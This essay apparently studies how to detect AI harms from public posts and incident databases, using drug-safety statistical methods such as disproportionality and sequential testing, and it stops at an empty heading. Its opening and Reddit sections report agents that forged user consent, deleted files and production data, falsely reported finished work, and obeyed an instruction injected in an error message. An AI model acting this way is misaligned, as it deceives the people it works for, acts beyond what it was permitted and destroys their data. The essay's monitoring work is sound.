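A less famous case may be a better example of early detection. Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, deleted files in the process, and then told the user that they had given the approval. By August 2026 the same group had listed several variants, in reports summarised by IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). One agent inserted fake user messages to simulate consent. Another imitated the user's writing style to forge an order to delete a directory of source code. Forged consent matters a great deal to anyone who relies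 on human approval as a safeguard, and it is easy to describe, so a developer could have started testing for it after the first post.

Most of the harm was minor or reversible. Among the exceptions, Claude Code destroyed a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and Google's Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive after an instruction to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the worst cases may reflect incompetence rather than scheming. This distinction matters less for early detection, since the files are gone either way, than for choosing a remedy. Better backups help against an incompetent agent but may not stop a deceptive one.

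### Checking the model's judgement

To see whether a language model could score the posts reliably, the researchers had two experts score 52 of them independently. They then compared nine models' scores with the experts' consensus, which was normally the average of the two experts' scores.

They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*. It equals 1 − *D*/*E*, where *D* is the average squared gap between two raters' scores and *E* is what that average would be if the scores were shuffled at random among the posts. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

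The two experts had an agreement score of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, and the worst of the nine models scored no higher than 0.40, so the choice of model matters.

Claude performed about as well as one more expert would have, which is good enough for this purpose. Its result does not show that it was better than the experts, because it was compared with the average of their two scores. An average has less random error than either score alone, so it is easier to agree with. If each expert's score is the post's true score plus independent error of the same typical size, a third expert no better than the first two would be expected to reach about 0.76 against that average. Claude's result is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts.

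A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. In the real data, only about 1 in 205 screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave that score to 0.25% of the 183,420 screened posts, it would produce about 460 false reports, or about half of the 895 that scored 5 or more. Agreement on a hand-picked set can't rule that out. Checking a random 200 of the 895 would give a fairly good estimate of the share that are correct. If 150 were correct, the true share would probably be between 69% and 81%.

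Missed incidents are harder to estimate. The screening step discarded about 3.2 million posts. If someone read 3,000 of them at random and found no real incident, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000, or about 3,200 missed reports, which is more than three times as many as the whole search found.

### What the rise in incidents shows

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month of the search and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and the number that combined AI with any negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

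This comparison rules out the explanation that people on X were simply complaining more about AI. Incidents grew 4.9-fold while screened posts grew 1.7-fold, so incidents per screened post rose about 2.9-fold. The increase is also far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that AI systems had become more inclined to misbehave.

Agent use was growing as well. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several new coding models followed by March. If five times as many people were running agents at the end of the search as at the start, the rise in reports could have happened without any change in how each agent behaved. The number of screened posts can't be used to estimate the number of agents, because those posts include complaints about every sort of chatbot.

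The people posting and the evidence they had may have changed too. A coding agent typically leaves a log of its commands on the screen, which is easy to screenshot. As people moved from chatting with models to letting them run commands, more of their complaints would have come with the evidence required for scoring. The matplotlib story also broke in mid-February, during the final month, and may have prompted readers to post experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use and changes in reporting could explain the rise.

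A team could remove part of the doubt by counting only incidents from accounts that were already posting about coding agents in October 2025. New accounts could not cause a rise within that group, though its members might still be using agents more. Repeating the comparison with a stricter threshold would also help. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a small shift in how the model scores borderline posts could change the count a lot. If the 182 higher-scoring incidents rose just as steeply, such a shift would be a much less likely explanation for the rise.

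### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. The press reported the increase, for example in The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

The headline was accurate, but June had been a quiet month. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original search. According to IT之家, the Observatory's earlier peak was 10.5 a day in March, and the rate reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. Over about five months, the rate fell by half, then rose to 8% above its previous high. If agent use kept growing throughout, as seems likely, the number of incidents per agent may well have fallen. The counts could also reflect people tiring of posting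 about agents by June.

By 9 August the Observatory had recorded 1,664 incidents, though news reports differ on whether that total covers only 2026. For comparison, Atherton reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. The gap shows how little of this behaviour reaches news-based records, but the two collections have very different standards. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) notes that most of the Observatory's incidents did no significant harm and that software developers posted most of those recorded this year.

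In one of its examples, an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get the member a place. The agent later apologised but could not put the other person back. The member could post about this, but the person it removed may not know that an AI was involved.

The OECD's automated monitor then picked up a news article about the July count and recorded it as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The model's explanation for the label includes injury to people through cyberattacks. Anyone who combined the two sources would count the July incidents twice, the second time as a single, much more frightening event.

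### A broader search on Reddit

A search for scheming can find only harms that resemble scheming. Rowe and colleagues instead looked for any negative concern or outcome connected with AI, and derived their categories from the posts. They used a filter to select 575,000 posts from 5.7 million. A language model then summarised each post, extracted short concepts such as "API token leaks", and grouped the most common concepts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

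When the researchers compared their categories with MIT's expert-made list of 24 AI risks, they found that the categories fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3. As one would expect from Reddit, users had little to say about the concentration of power, and a category on cyberattacks did not mention weapons development. The posts also produced a subcategory that the expert list lacked, for delivery drivers and other gig workers who believed that an algorithm was cutting their pay.

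The researchers checked their filter on 100 posts, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. It had classified 84 correctly. Its *precision*, the share of accepted posts that were relevant, was 0.70, and its *recall*, the share of relevant posts that it accepted, was 0.97. At that precision, about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts probably don't belong. The researchers tolerated these errors in order to miss fewer harms.

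The recall figure is too high because the test sample had equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, while the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. The published figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was wrongly rejected. If the same 2% error rate held for all rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall on the full collection was closer to 0.80. Because this estimate is based on a single error, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99. Anyone testing such a filter should spend most of their reading time on rejected posts, which is tedious but inexpensive.

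Rowe and colleagues examined three growing harms closely:

- **Agents that users could not supervise.** In one post, a coding assistant hit an installation error, obeyed a malicious command hidden in the error message, and gave a hacker access to the computer. Other users complained that agents had reported success on work they never did.
- **Premature adoption of AI at work.** These complaints grew steadily, with no single event behind them. Employees described executives who ordered them to use AI without knowing what it could do, leaving staff to correct the output.
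- **Grief over discontinued companions.** About 8,500 posts fell into this group, more than half of them in three forums. After the spike of August 2025 came another in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good.

The second of these would be hard to find any other way, because journalists don't report a single badly run software rollout as an incident, and no individual complaint stands out. The pattern becomes visible only when such complaints gradually make up a larger share of all posts.

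The researchers claim that their method shortens the detection of harms "from months to days". Their evidence is that grief posts appeared within days of each product change. But they built their categories in 2026 from the full 18 months of posts, so no grief category existed in August 2025. They have shown that relevant posts appear within days, but not that their system would have recognised a new harm that quickly. The claim is much more believable for a harm that already has a category.

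### Forums about a known problem

A team can also read a forum devoted to a single problem. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin collected 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 in two Reddit communities, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They used language models to help identify 14 themes, then grouped these into five broader kinds of experience. The most common, at about 39% of posts, was difficulty controlling one's use, including dependency, relapse and attempts to recover. The percentages in the published breakdown imply a total of about 1,185 posts rather than 2,428, so the exact shares may be unreliable.

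Like a support group, r/ChatbotAddiction formed around a harm its members had already recognized, so searching it can't uncover that harm, but its posts show how users experience dependency. One user described using a chatbot heavily for a year, until it produced something so upsetting that they stopped out of guilt and shame. Details like these can improve a case definition or suggest questions for a survey.

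Members of r/ChatbotAddiction mostly describe what has happened to them, while r/AIDangers is largely about what might happen to everyone. About 12% of the posts concerned existential and similar risks. Fear of these risks can itself be a harm, but a sudden increase in it might only be a reaction to a frightening new film.

### What health agencies learned from searches and posts

Health researchers have already gone through a period of enthusiasm for this kind of data. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate flu levels a week or two before the CDC could publish figures based on doctors' reports. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with past flu data and kept the few dozen that fitted best.

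Google Flu Trends largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, then overestimated flu after Google revised it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, they were about double the CDC's. Likely causes include alarming news coverage, which led healthy people to search for symptoms, and Google's search page, which had begun suggesting health-related searches. A simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

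X and Reddit also change what they show people, and AI makes the news far more often than flu does. The lesson applies mainly to measuring trends, though. Nobody examined patients for Flu Trends, whereas the transcript searches start from individual cases that somebody can read. A team can therefore trust a well-documented post about forged consent but distrust a chart of how many such posts there were. The researchers who criticised Flu Trends also found that combining it with the CDC's data worked better than using either alone. For AI, the slower but more reliable data might come from a regular survey of users or from developers' counts.

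A European project called WEB-RADR tested social media as a source of drug-safety signals. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2018), Caster, Dietrich and colleagues gathered several million Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from 2012 to 2015 and checked whether standard statistical methods would have picked out side effects that were later confirmed.

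The researchers measured success by the probability that a method ranks a real side effect above a false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods applied to the posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53. Ordinary reports in the World Health Organization's database gave somewhat better results, at 0.55 to 0.69. On the larger of two test sets, the best method flagged 16% of the real side effects before their official recognition when using the posts, compared with 33% when using the database. The researchers advised against using social media for broad searches at the expense of other work. The project's later recommendations allowed for narrower uses, such as monitoring drug abuse and medicines taken during pregnancy.

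This is the most discouraging evidence against searching posts for AI harms, but there are reasons to expect better results. Software in 2015 struggled to recognise side effects described in slang, which current language models handle much more easily. Drug agencies also already had decades of reports from doctors, a stronger alternative to public posts than exists for AI harms. And the cause of an AI harm is often easier to identify, because someone whose agent has just deleted a folder can often see the command that did it, whereas someone with a headache has to guess whether a pill caused it.

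That last advantage doesn't apply to slow psychological harms. A user who sleeps badly and drifts away from friends after months with a companion app is in much the same position as the patient with the headache. The WEB-RADR result is probably a fair guide to how well a broad search of posts would detect such harms.

### Which harms people post about

Searching public posts works best for harms that users notice, can explain in a few sentences, can prove with a screenshot and have no reason to hide. Files deleted by an AI tool meet all four conditions. So does a sudden change in an AI companion's personality, at least on a forum where other members feel the same. People are also more likely to post about harms that surprise them. Once file deletions become familiar, users may just restore a backup without posting, and the number of posts will fall even if deletions are as common as before.

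Shame discourages people from posting about many other harms, though how much depends on the platform. A developer who posts on X under a real name may complain freely about a coding agent but be very unlikely to mention an addiction to sexual role-play. The same person might describe the addiction in detail under a pseudonym on r/ChatbotAddiction. Many professional developers also can't publish a transcript without breaching confidentiality, so a search of X may miss incidents inside banks and hospitals, where an agent can do more damage than on a hobbyist's laptop.

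Offenders who post about criminal uses mostly share techniques rather than complaints, as on r/deepfakes, so a search for words like "shocked" and "scared" would miss their posts. A team looking for these harms needs different search terms, such as phrases people use to ask for help with a particular tool, and should expect the most careful offenders to post nothing.

Searches of public posts miss harms that nobody notices, which is a particular problem for tracking scheming. The Observatory's collection includes only incidents that somebody caught. If an agent forges its user's consent convincingly, the user won't know there is anything to post about. If agents become better at concealment, the monthly count could fall while the behaviour becomes more common, and only people with access to the agents' full logs could tell.

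## Testing whether a cluster of reports is unusual

A forum post or a report form can show that a harm happened to somebody. If twelve people report the same harm, the next step is to find out whether twelve is a lot. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people used the product, which outsiders rarely know for AI systems and drug agencies often don't know for medicines. Drug agencies therefore usually look for *disproportionality*, using only the reports to check whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

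### Comparing shares of reports

In this invented example, a database holds 6,400 reports about chatbots. Twelve of the 400 reports on chatbot A are about delusions, compared with 30 of the 6,000 on all other chatbots.

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | *a* = 12 | *b* = 388 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 30 | *d* = 5,970 | 6,000 |
| Total | 42 | 6,358 | 6,400 |

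Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the most common measures, including these three:

- The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) divides one share by the other: [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]. Here it is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6.
- The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) uses odds in place of shares: (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*), which is about 6.2. The two measures are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of both groups' reports.
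- The **information component** (IC) compares the observed count with the count there would be if delusions made up the same share of every product's reports. That expected count is *E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of reports. Here it is 400 × 42/6,400 = 2.625. The version with a correction for small counts is log₂[(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5/3.125) = 2.

An IC of 0 means the count is as expected, and each additional point means a doubling, so an IC of 2 is a fourfold excess. This fourfold excess is lower than the PRR of 6 partly because the expected count includes chatbot A's own reports, and partly because the IC formula adds one half to both the observed and expected counts.

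These figures don't show that chatbot A's users are six times as likely to become deluded. If they seldom report ordinary bugs, delusions will make up a larger share of their reports. Cutroneo and colleagues criticize many published drug studies for treating a ratio of reports as a ratio of risks. They also warn against treating an unremarkable ratio as evidence of safety.

### Thresholds and small counts

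Under the usual rule for the PRR, a cluster counts as unusual if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the whole table is from what chance would produce, and for chatbot A it is about 32. For the ROR, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 1, and here the interval runs from 3.1 to 12.1.

For the IC, the lower end has to be above 0. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* gives the standard approximation for it:

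IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3(*a* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(*a* + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For chatbot A this is about 1.02, so the cluster passes all three tests.

The added halves matter most when counts are small. Suppose another chatbot, B, has only 20 reports, one of which concerns a delusion. The expected count is 0.13, so that one report is 7.6 times the expected number. Without a correction, chatbot B would look worse than chatbot A, whose 12 reports are 4.6 times the expected number. With the added halves, B's excess falls to 2.4 times, and its IC₀₂₅ is −2.5, well below the threshold. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls an estimate towards "nothing unusual" when there is little evidence.

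Shrinkage also delays detection. Under this formula, two reports can never pass the threshold, however unexpected they are, and three pass only if the expected count is below about 0.33. So the two forum posts about Sydney would not have passed. A team that uses these tests still needs someone to read each serious report when it arrives.

### How news about one product can hide another

Suppose a newspaper story about delusions and a different chatbot now prompts 300 more people to report delusions involving chatbots other than A. The second row of the table becomes 330 delusion reports out of 6,300, or 5.2%. Chatbot A still has 12 out of 400, or 3%, so its PRR drops from 6 to about 0.6, although nothing about chatbot A has changed.

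Drug researchers call this *masking*. It can also happen within a single product. If chatbot A's company raised its prices and 1,600 customers complained about their bills, delusions would make up only 12 of 2,000 reports, and the original PRR of 6 would fall to 1.2.

A team can check for masking by repeating the calculation without the reports that may be causing it. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, repeated its calculation once without reports of infections and once without reports on similar treatments. For chatbots, a team could repeat it once without reports on the product in the news and once without billing complaints.

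Masking may be a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But when the study compared ADHD drugs only with each other, one drug accounted for 51.3% of the reports, so the study had to repeat the analysis with a wider comparison group. A database of chatbot reports would probably be small, and more than half of the reports could easily be about ChatGPT.

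### Tests over time

A second family of tests compares a product's current reports with its past reports. Suppose chatbot A normally gets four delusion reports a month. If reports arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here 2. A common alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 10 reports. Chance alone would produce 10 or more in about 0.8% of months, or roughly once in ten years.

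Reports about AI are often not independent, because one well-known case leads people to report others. If this makes the variance twice the average, about 4.6% of months will have 10 or more reports by chance, which is more than one month every two years. A team should therefore measure how much its own counts vary before it sets a limit.

A monthly limit also misses slow increases. Four months with 7, 8, 7 and 9 reports would not set off an alarm, although the total is 31 and the normal total is 16. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, can catch such increases by adding up small excesses. The sum starts at zero, and each month the team adds the new count minus a reference value. If the sum goes negative, the team resets it to zero. With a reference value of 6, these four months give sums of 1, 3, 4 and 7. If the alarm level is 7, the fourth month triggers it. Raising the alarm level reduces false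 alarms but delays the detection of real increases.

Checking often creates a problem of its own. A team that tests each week's new reports separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests deal with this by fixing the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The best known is the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which the United States has used to monitor new childhood vaccines. Each time a case arrives, the test calculates:

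LLR = *n* ln(*n*/*μ*) − (*n* − *μ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases so far and *μ* is the number that would have occurred anyway. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better a raised rate explains the data than the normal rate does, and it is set to zero when *n* is below *μ*. An alarm goes off if the LLR passes a limit chosen in advance. If the plan is to monitor until the expected number of cases reaches 10, with a 5% chance of a false alarm overall, the limit is about 3.5. When *μ* reaches 4, an alarm requires 11 cases. A single test at that point would require only 9, because it wouldn't have to allow for continuous checking.

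Leite (2018) found 31 systems that monitored vaccines in near real time, and versions of MaxSPRT were the most common tests. But only 75% of the studies dealt with confounding, such as age differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* (Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira, 2025) extends the test to account for such differences.

The basic test also requires *μ*, which depends on how many people use the product and how often the harm happens without it. A binomial version can avoid the need for *μ* by comparing two periods or groups, such as the week before an AI model update and the week after. If use stays level and the update has no effect, each complaint is equally likely to fall in either week. Of 20 complaints, 15 or more would then fall in the second week only about 2% of the time. This test would work better for a change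 with a clear date, such as the one at Replika in February 2023, than for a harm that takes months to develop.

### The RotaShield vaccine

In 1999, a few reports led the United States to stop using RotaShield, a vaccine against a severe stomach infection in infants, though simply comparing the number of reports with the expected number would have raised no alarm. The vaccine had been licensed on 31 August 1998. In trials before its approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but the package insert mentioned the condition and the authorities decided to watch for it.

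CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, reported to the vaccine reporting system VAERS by 7 July 1999. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. To judge whether this was unusual, the CDC used hospital records from New York, where the normal rate was 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year. Infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses by 1 June, and counting one week after each dose gave roughly 29,000 infant-years. Chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in that time, and the reports contained 11 comparable cases. Because 11 is below the expected number, the sequential test MaxSPRT would have given a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of zero.

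The CDC did not take this as reassurance, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. It looked at two sources that didn't depend on anyone choosing to report:

- At Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, because only one case fell within that week.
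- In Minnesota, 5 of 18 infants with the condition had received the vaccine, all within the previous two weeks. Three fell ill within seven days. At New York's normal rate, the doses given in Minnesota would have led to about half a case in that time by chance.

The CDC considered none of this conclusive, but the three sources were consistent with one another, and rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country. In July it recommended postponing the vaccine. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* reports that by 15 October, VAERS had received reports of 57 confirmed or presumptive cases that began within a week of a dose. Publicity probably prompted some of these reports, but further CDC studies had found a strong association with the vaccine. The CDC withdrew its recommendation on 22 October, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market that month.

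An AI team could easily have a dozen worrying reports but no statistical excess, as the CDC did in July 1999. The team would then need counts of both users and cases, which for chatbots would usually come from the developer's own records.

### False alarms from testing many pairs

The CDC was watching for one condition after one vaccine. A team that monitors 50 AI products for 20 kinds of harm has 1,000 product-harm pairs to test. If a pair with no real connection has a 2.5% chance of passing the threshold, the team can expect up to 25 false alarms, and it will get new ones as more reports arrive. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not adequately address this problem.

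One remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. The most common method ranks the 1,000 pairs by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real connection. To keep the false discovery rate to 10%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.0001, the second smallest with 0.0002, and so on. It then flags the last pair that is below its limit and every pair ranked before it. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, a paper on a European system for studying medicines in pregnancy, describes several such methods as about equally good. It presents the next step, in which experts decide which results deserve attention, as the most important.

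A team can also estimate how many of its alarms are false by shuffling the product names among the reports. This breaks any real link between products and harms, so whatever the test still flags is spurious. If the real data produce 40 alarms and the shuffled data average 6, about 15% of the 40 are probably false. *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) did this with the World Health Organization's drug database and found that, in large sets of reports, about 1 in 10 flagged pairs was spurious.

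Too many false alarms can also make reviewers worse at their job. In Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Niklas Norén of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the WHO's database, warns that when software finds nearly every duplicate report but also flags huge numbers of false matches, the people checking the results can get tired or bored and miss real duplicates. Norén treats disproportionality as a way to decide which reports people should read first, which seems the right role for it with reports of AI harms as well.

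### Whether anyone has tried this on AI reports

A search found no published disproportionality analysis of AI incident reports, though one may exist. Mengesha and colleagues write that there is no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

Abraham and colleagues tested for unusual months over time. In their adjusted series for deepfakes, no month exceeded the limit of two standard deviations above the average, even though the raw count rose steeply. This is partly because the curved time trend in their model would absorb much of a gradual rise.

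Abraham and colleagues could run a stricter check on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. They compared those reports with the AI Incident Database using a *changepoint* method, which divides a series wherever its average appears to shift. The collision reports had five shifts between 2019 and early 2025. The incident database showed only two of these, plus one that didn't match. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but press coverage caused an increase in the incident database. The comparison is slightly unfair to the database, which also includes accidents outside California. Still, it suggests that even a sophisticated test is of little use on data that mainly reflect news coverage.

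Cleaning the data can matter more than the choice of test. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, they found 2 full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, the probability of a rise that large would be about 0.6%. But only 6 of the 2025 matches were individual cases, while both of the 2024 matches were. Under the same assumption, the probability of a rise from 2 to 6 is about 14%, which is weak evidence of a real increase even before adjusting for growth in chatbot use.

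AI medical devices come closest to having the right kind of data, because manufacturers must report problems to the US Food and Drug Administration using shared problem codes, but reports are scarce. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports in the agency's database for only 52 of 903 devices. They used the data to study recalls, not disproportionality. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* counted 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The vast majority were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so comparing a device with all others would mostly mean comparing it with those two.

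### What stands in the way

Outside medicine, AI products have no shared codes. People reporting the same problem might name ChatGPT, GPT-4o, or an app that runs on an undisclosed OpenAI model. If a team files these reports under three names, each group may fall below the threshold and the team may miss a real cluster. If it groups them all together, it may blame the model for a fault in the app.

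Chatbot versions complicate the test because separating reports by version can either strengthen a signal or hide it. Suppose chatbot A's 400 reports are spread evenly over five versions, with about 0.5 reports of delusions expected for each. If all 12 reports of delusions come from one version, separating the versions makes the signal much stronger, with an IC of about 3.6. If the 12 are also spread evenly, each version has two or three, and none passes the threshold. Since nobody knows in advance which is true, a team should test the reports both combined and separated by version, and count the extra tests when it estimates false alarms.

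The team also has to choose what to compare a chatbot with. In a database that includes self-driving cars and facial recognition, almost any chatbot will have a disproportionate share of reports about delusions, because it holds conversations with people. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and then trying narrower comparisons. For AI, I would give more weight to the narrower comparisons, such as one companion app against others, if there are enough reports.

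### The smallest dataset worth testing

The study that shuffled drug names recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other collections. These minimums are meant to limit false alarms, and its researchers expected small databases to miss many real problems. The size of the problem that a database can detect is easy to work out. Suppose a product accounts for 5% of all reports and a harm for 1%:

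| Reports in the database | Expected reports of this harm for this product | Reports needed to pass the IC threshold | Smallest detectable excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 times |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.8 times |

AI reports don't come from one national system with common rules, so 5,000 reports, after removing duplicates, is the safer minimum. The AI Incident Database is too small, with fewer than 2,000 incidents of all kinds. The OECD's monitor lists enough entries, but too many are duplicates or not really incidents. The 575,000 Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected are probably the best public data for a first attempt. A language model could extract the product and the harm from each post, and the team could then shuffle the product names across posts to estimate how many of its alarms were spurious.

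More advanced methods need far more data. *Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods* (Duru, Ezeja and colleagues) reviewed 12 drug-safety studies and found that machine learning did better than disproportionality in nine. But the databases held between 4.1 million and 65 million reports, and the studies relied on lists of known side effects, while no such list exists for AI harms.

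With fewer than 500 reports, it is better to read them all. At ten minutes each, 500 reports would take one person about two weeks. The reader might also notice that four people used the same odd phrase for what happened to them, which a two-by-two table would not show.

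## Correcting for who reports and when

Reading every report still misses the victims who never sent one. If one victim in ten always reports, the trend in reports is still roughly accurate, because reports double when cases double. But if a newspaper story raises the share to two in ten, reports double even though the number of cases stays the same. Drug agencies have spent decades studying *reporting bias*, the systematic difference between the harms that occur and the harms people report.

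### Harms that nobody reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not reached it, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

The median estimate is about 17 cases per report, but the middle half of estimates ranges from 6 to 50. Twelve reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 70 to 600 cases, so multiplying by a standard factor is little better than guessing.

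Severe harms also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85% of cases went unreported in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases had reached the national monitoring programme. But staff at one Australian centre had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

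Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI harms gets reported. The AI Incident Database misses even some incidents that the press has covered. Much of its first batch came from the top three pages of Google results, according to its *Initial Collection Methodology*. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, said in Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that contributors still don't submit every incident journalists cover.

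Some kinds of incidents are more likely to be missing than others. More than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton points out that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the press names Meta but not the tool that made the fake video. A count by company would therefore make Meta look worse than it should and the toolmaker look better.

A team could estimate the reporting rate by copying the design of the drug studies. It might ask 5,000 randomly chosen chatbot users whether a chatbot had harmed them in the past year and, if so, whom they told. If 50 described a harm and 2 of them had reported it publicly, the rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. Even this wide range would be better than a figure borrowed from medicine.

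### Publicity and lawsuits

News can prompt people to report harms they would not have reported otherwise. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, compared 412,901 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with several kinds of publicity about the drugs. Reports tended to rise with news coverage, Google searches and the FDA's own safety actions. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Adverse event reporting by numbers* (2008) summarises a study of statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, in which bad publicity could more than double the voluntary reports about one drug. Publicity could also create a 500–600% difference in reports between drugs with identical risk.

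Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, doubted that such surges were typical. For 43 drugs with an FDA safety alert, they compared reports in the two quarters before the alert with reports in the two quarters after, then did the same for a sham alert dated five quarters earlier. Reports rose by at least half for 7 drugs after the real alerts and for 7 after the sham ones. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* similarly found that reports increased after alerts for only 11 of 31 drugs.

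The sham dates are a questionable baseline, though, because the year after each sham alert was the year just before the real one, when growing numbers of reports may have persuaded the FDA to act. When Hoffman and colleagues counted only reports of the specific harm named in the alert, the median change was a 59% rise in the year after a sham alert and a 5% fall in the year after a real one. This part of the study also left out harms with fewer than five reports in the quarter before the alert, so it can't show how publicity affects reporting of a harm that hardly anyone has reported yet, as is usually the case for a new AI harm when the first big story appears.

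Lawsuits can also cause surges in reports. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) found that attorneys disproportionately reported bowel disease in people who had taken an acne drug. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a broader check in which two FDA officials classified 65% of 27,918 reports about metoclopramide, a stomach drug, as connected with litigation. When they repeated the agency's disproportionality tests without such reports, most signals stayed the same, but about 4% of all signals appeared for the first time because the lawsuit reports had masked them.

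Lawyers' television advertisements may affect the number of reports less than the lawsuits themselves do. Tippett and Chen found no significant link between the volume of advertising and the volume of reports. This is compatible with the FDA officials' finding, since a law firm may file its clients' reports long after those clients responded to the advertisement.

Lawyers will probably concentrate on AI companies that can pay damages. A hobbyist's companion app could cause the same harm as ChatGPT without prompting a lawsuit. A team should therefore record whether each report came from a user, a relative, a lawyer or a journalist, and repeat its analysis without the lawyers' reports. It should still keep those reports, because a court filing may contain the best available transcript.

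### New products and late reports

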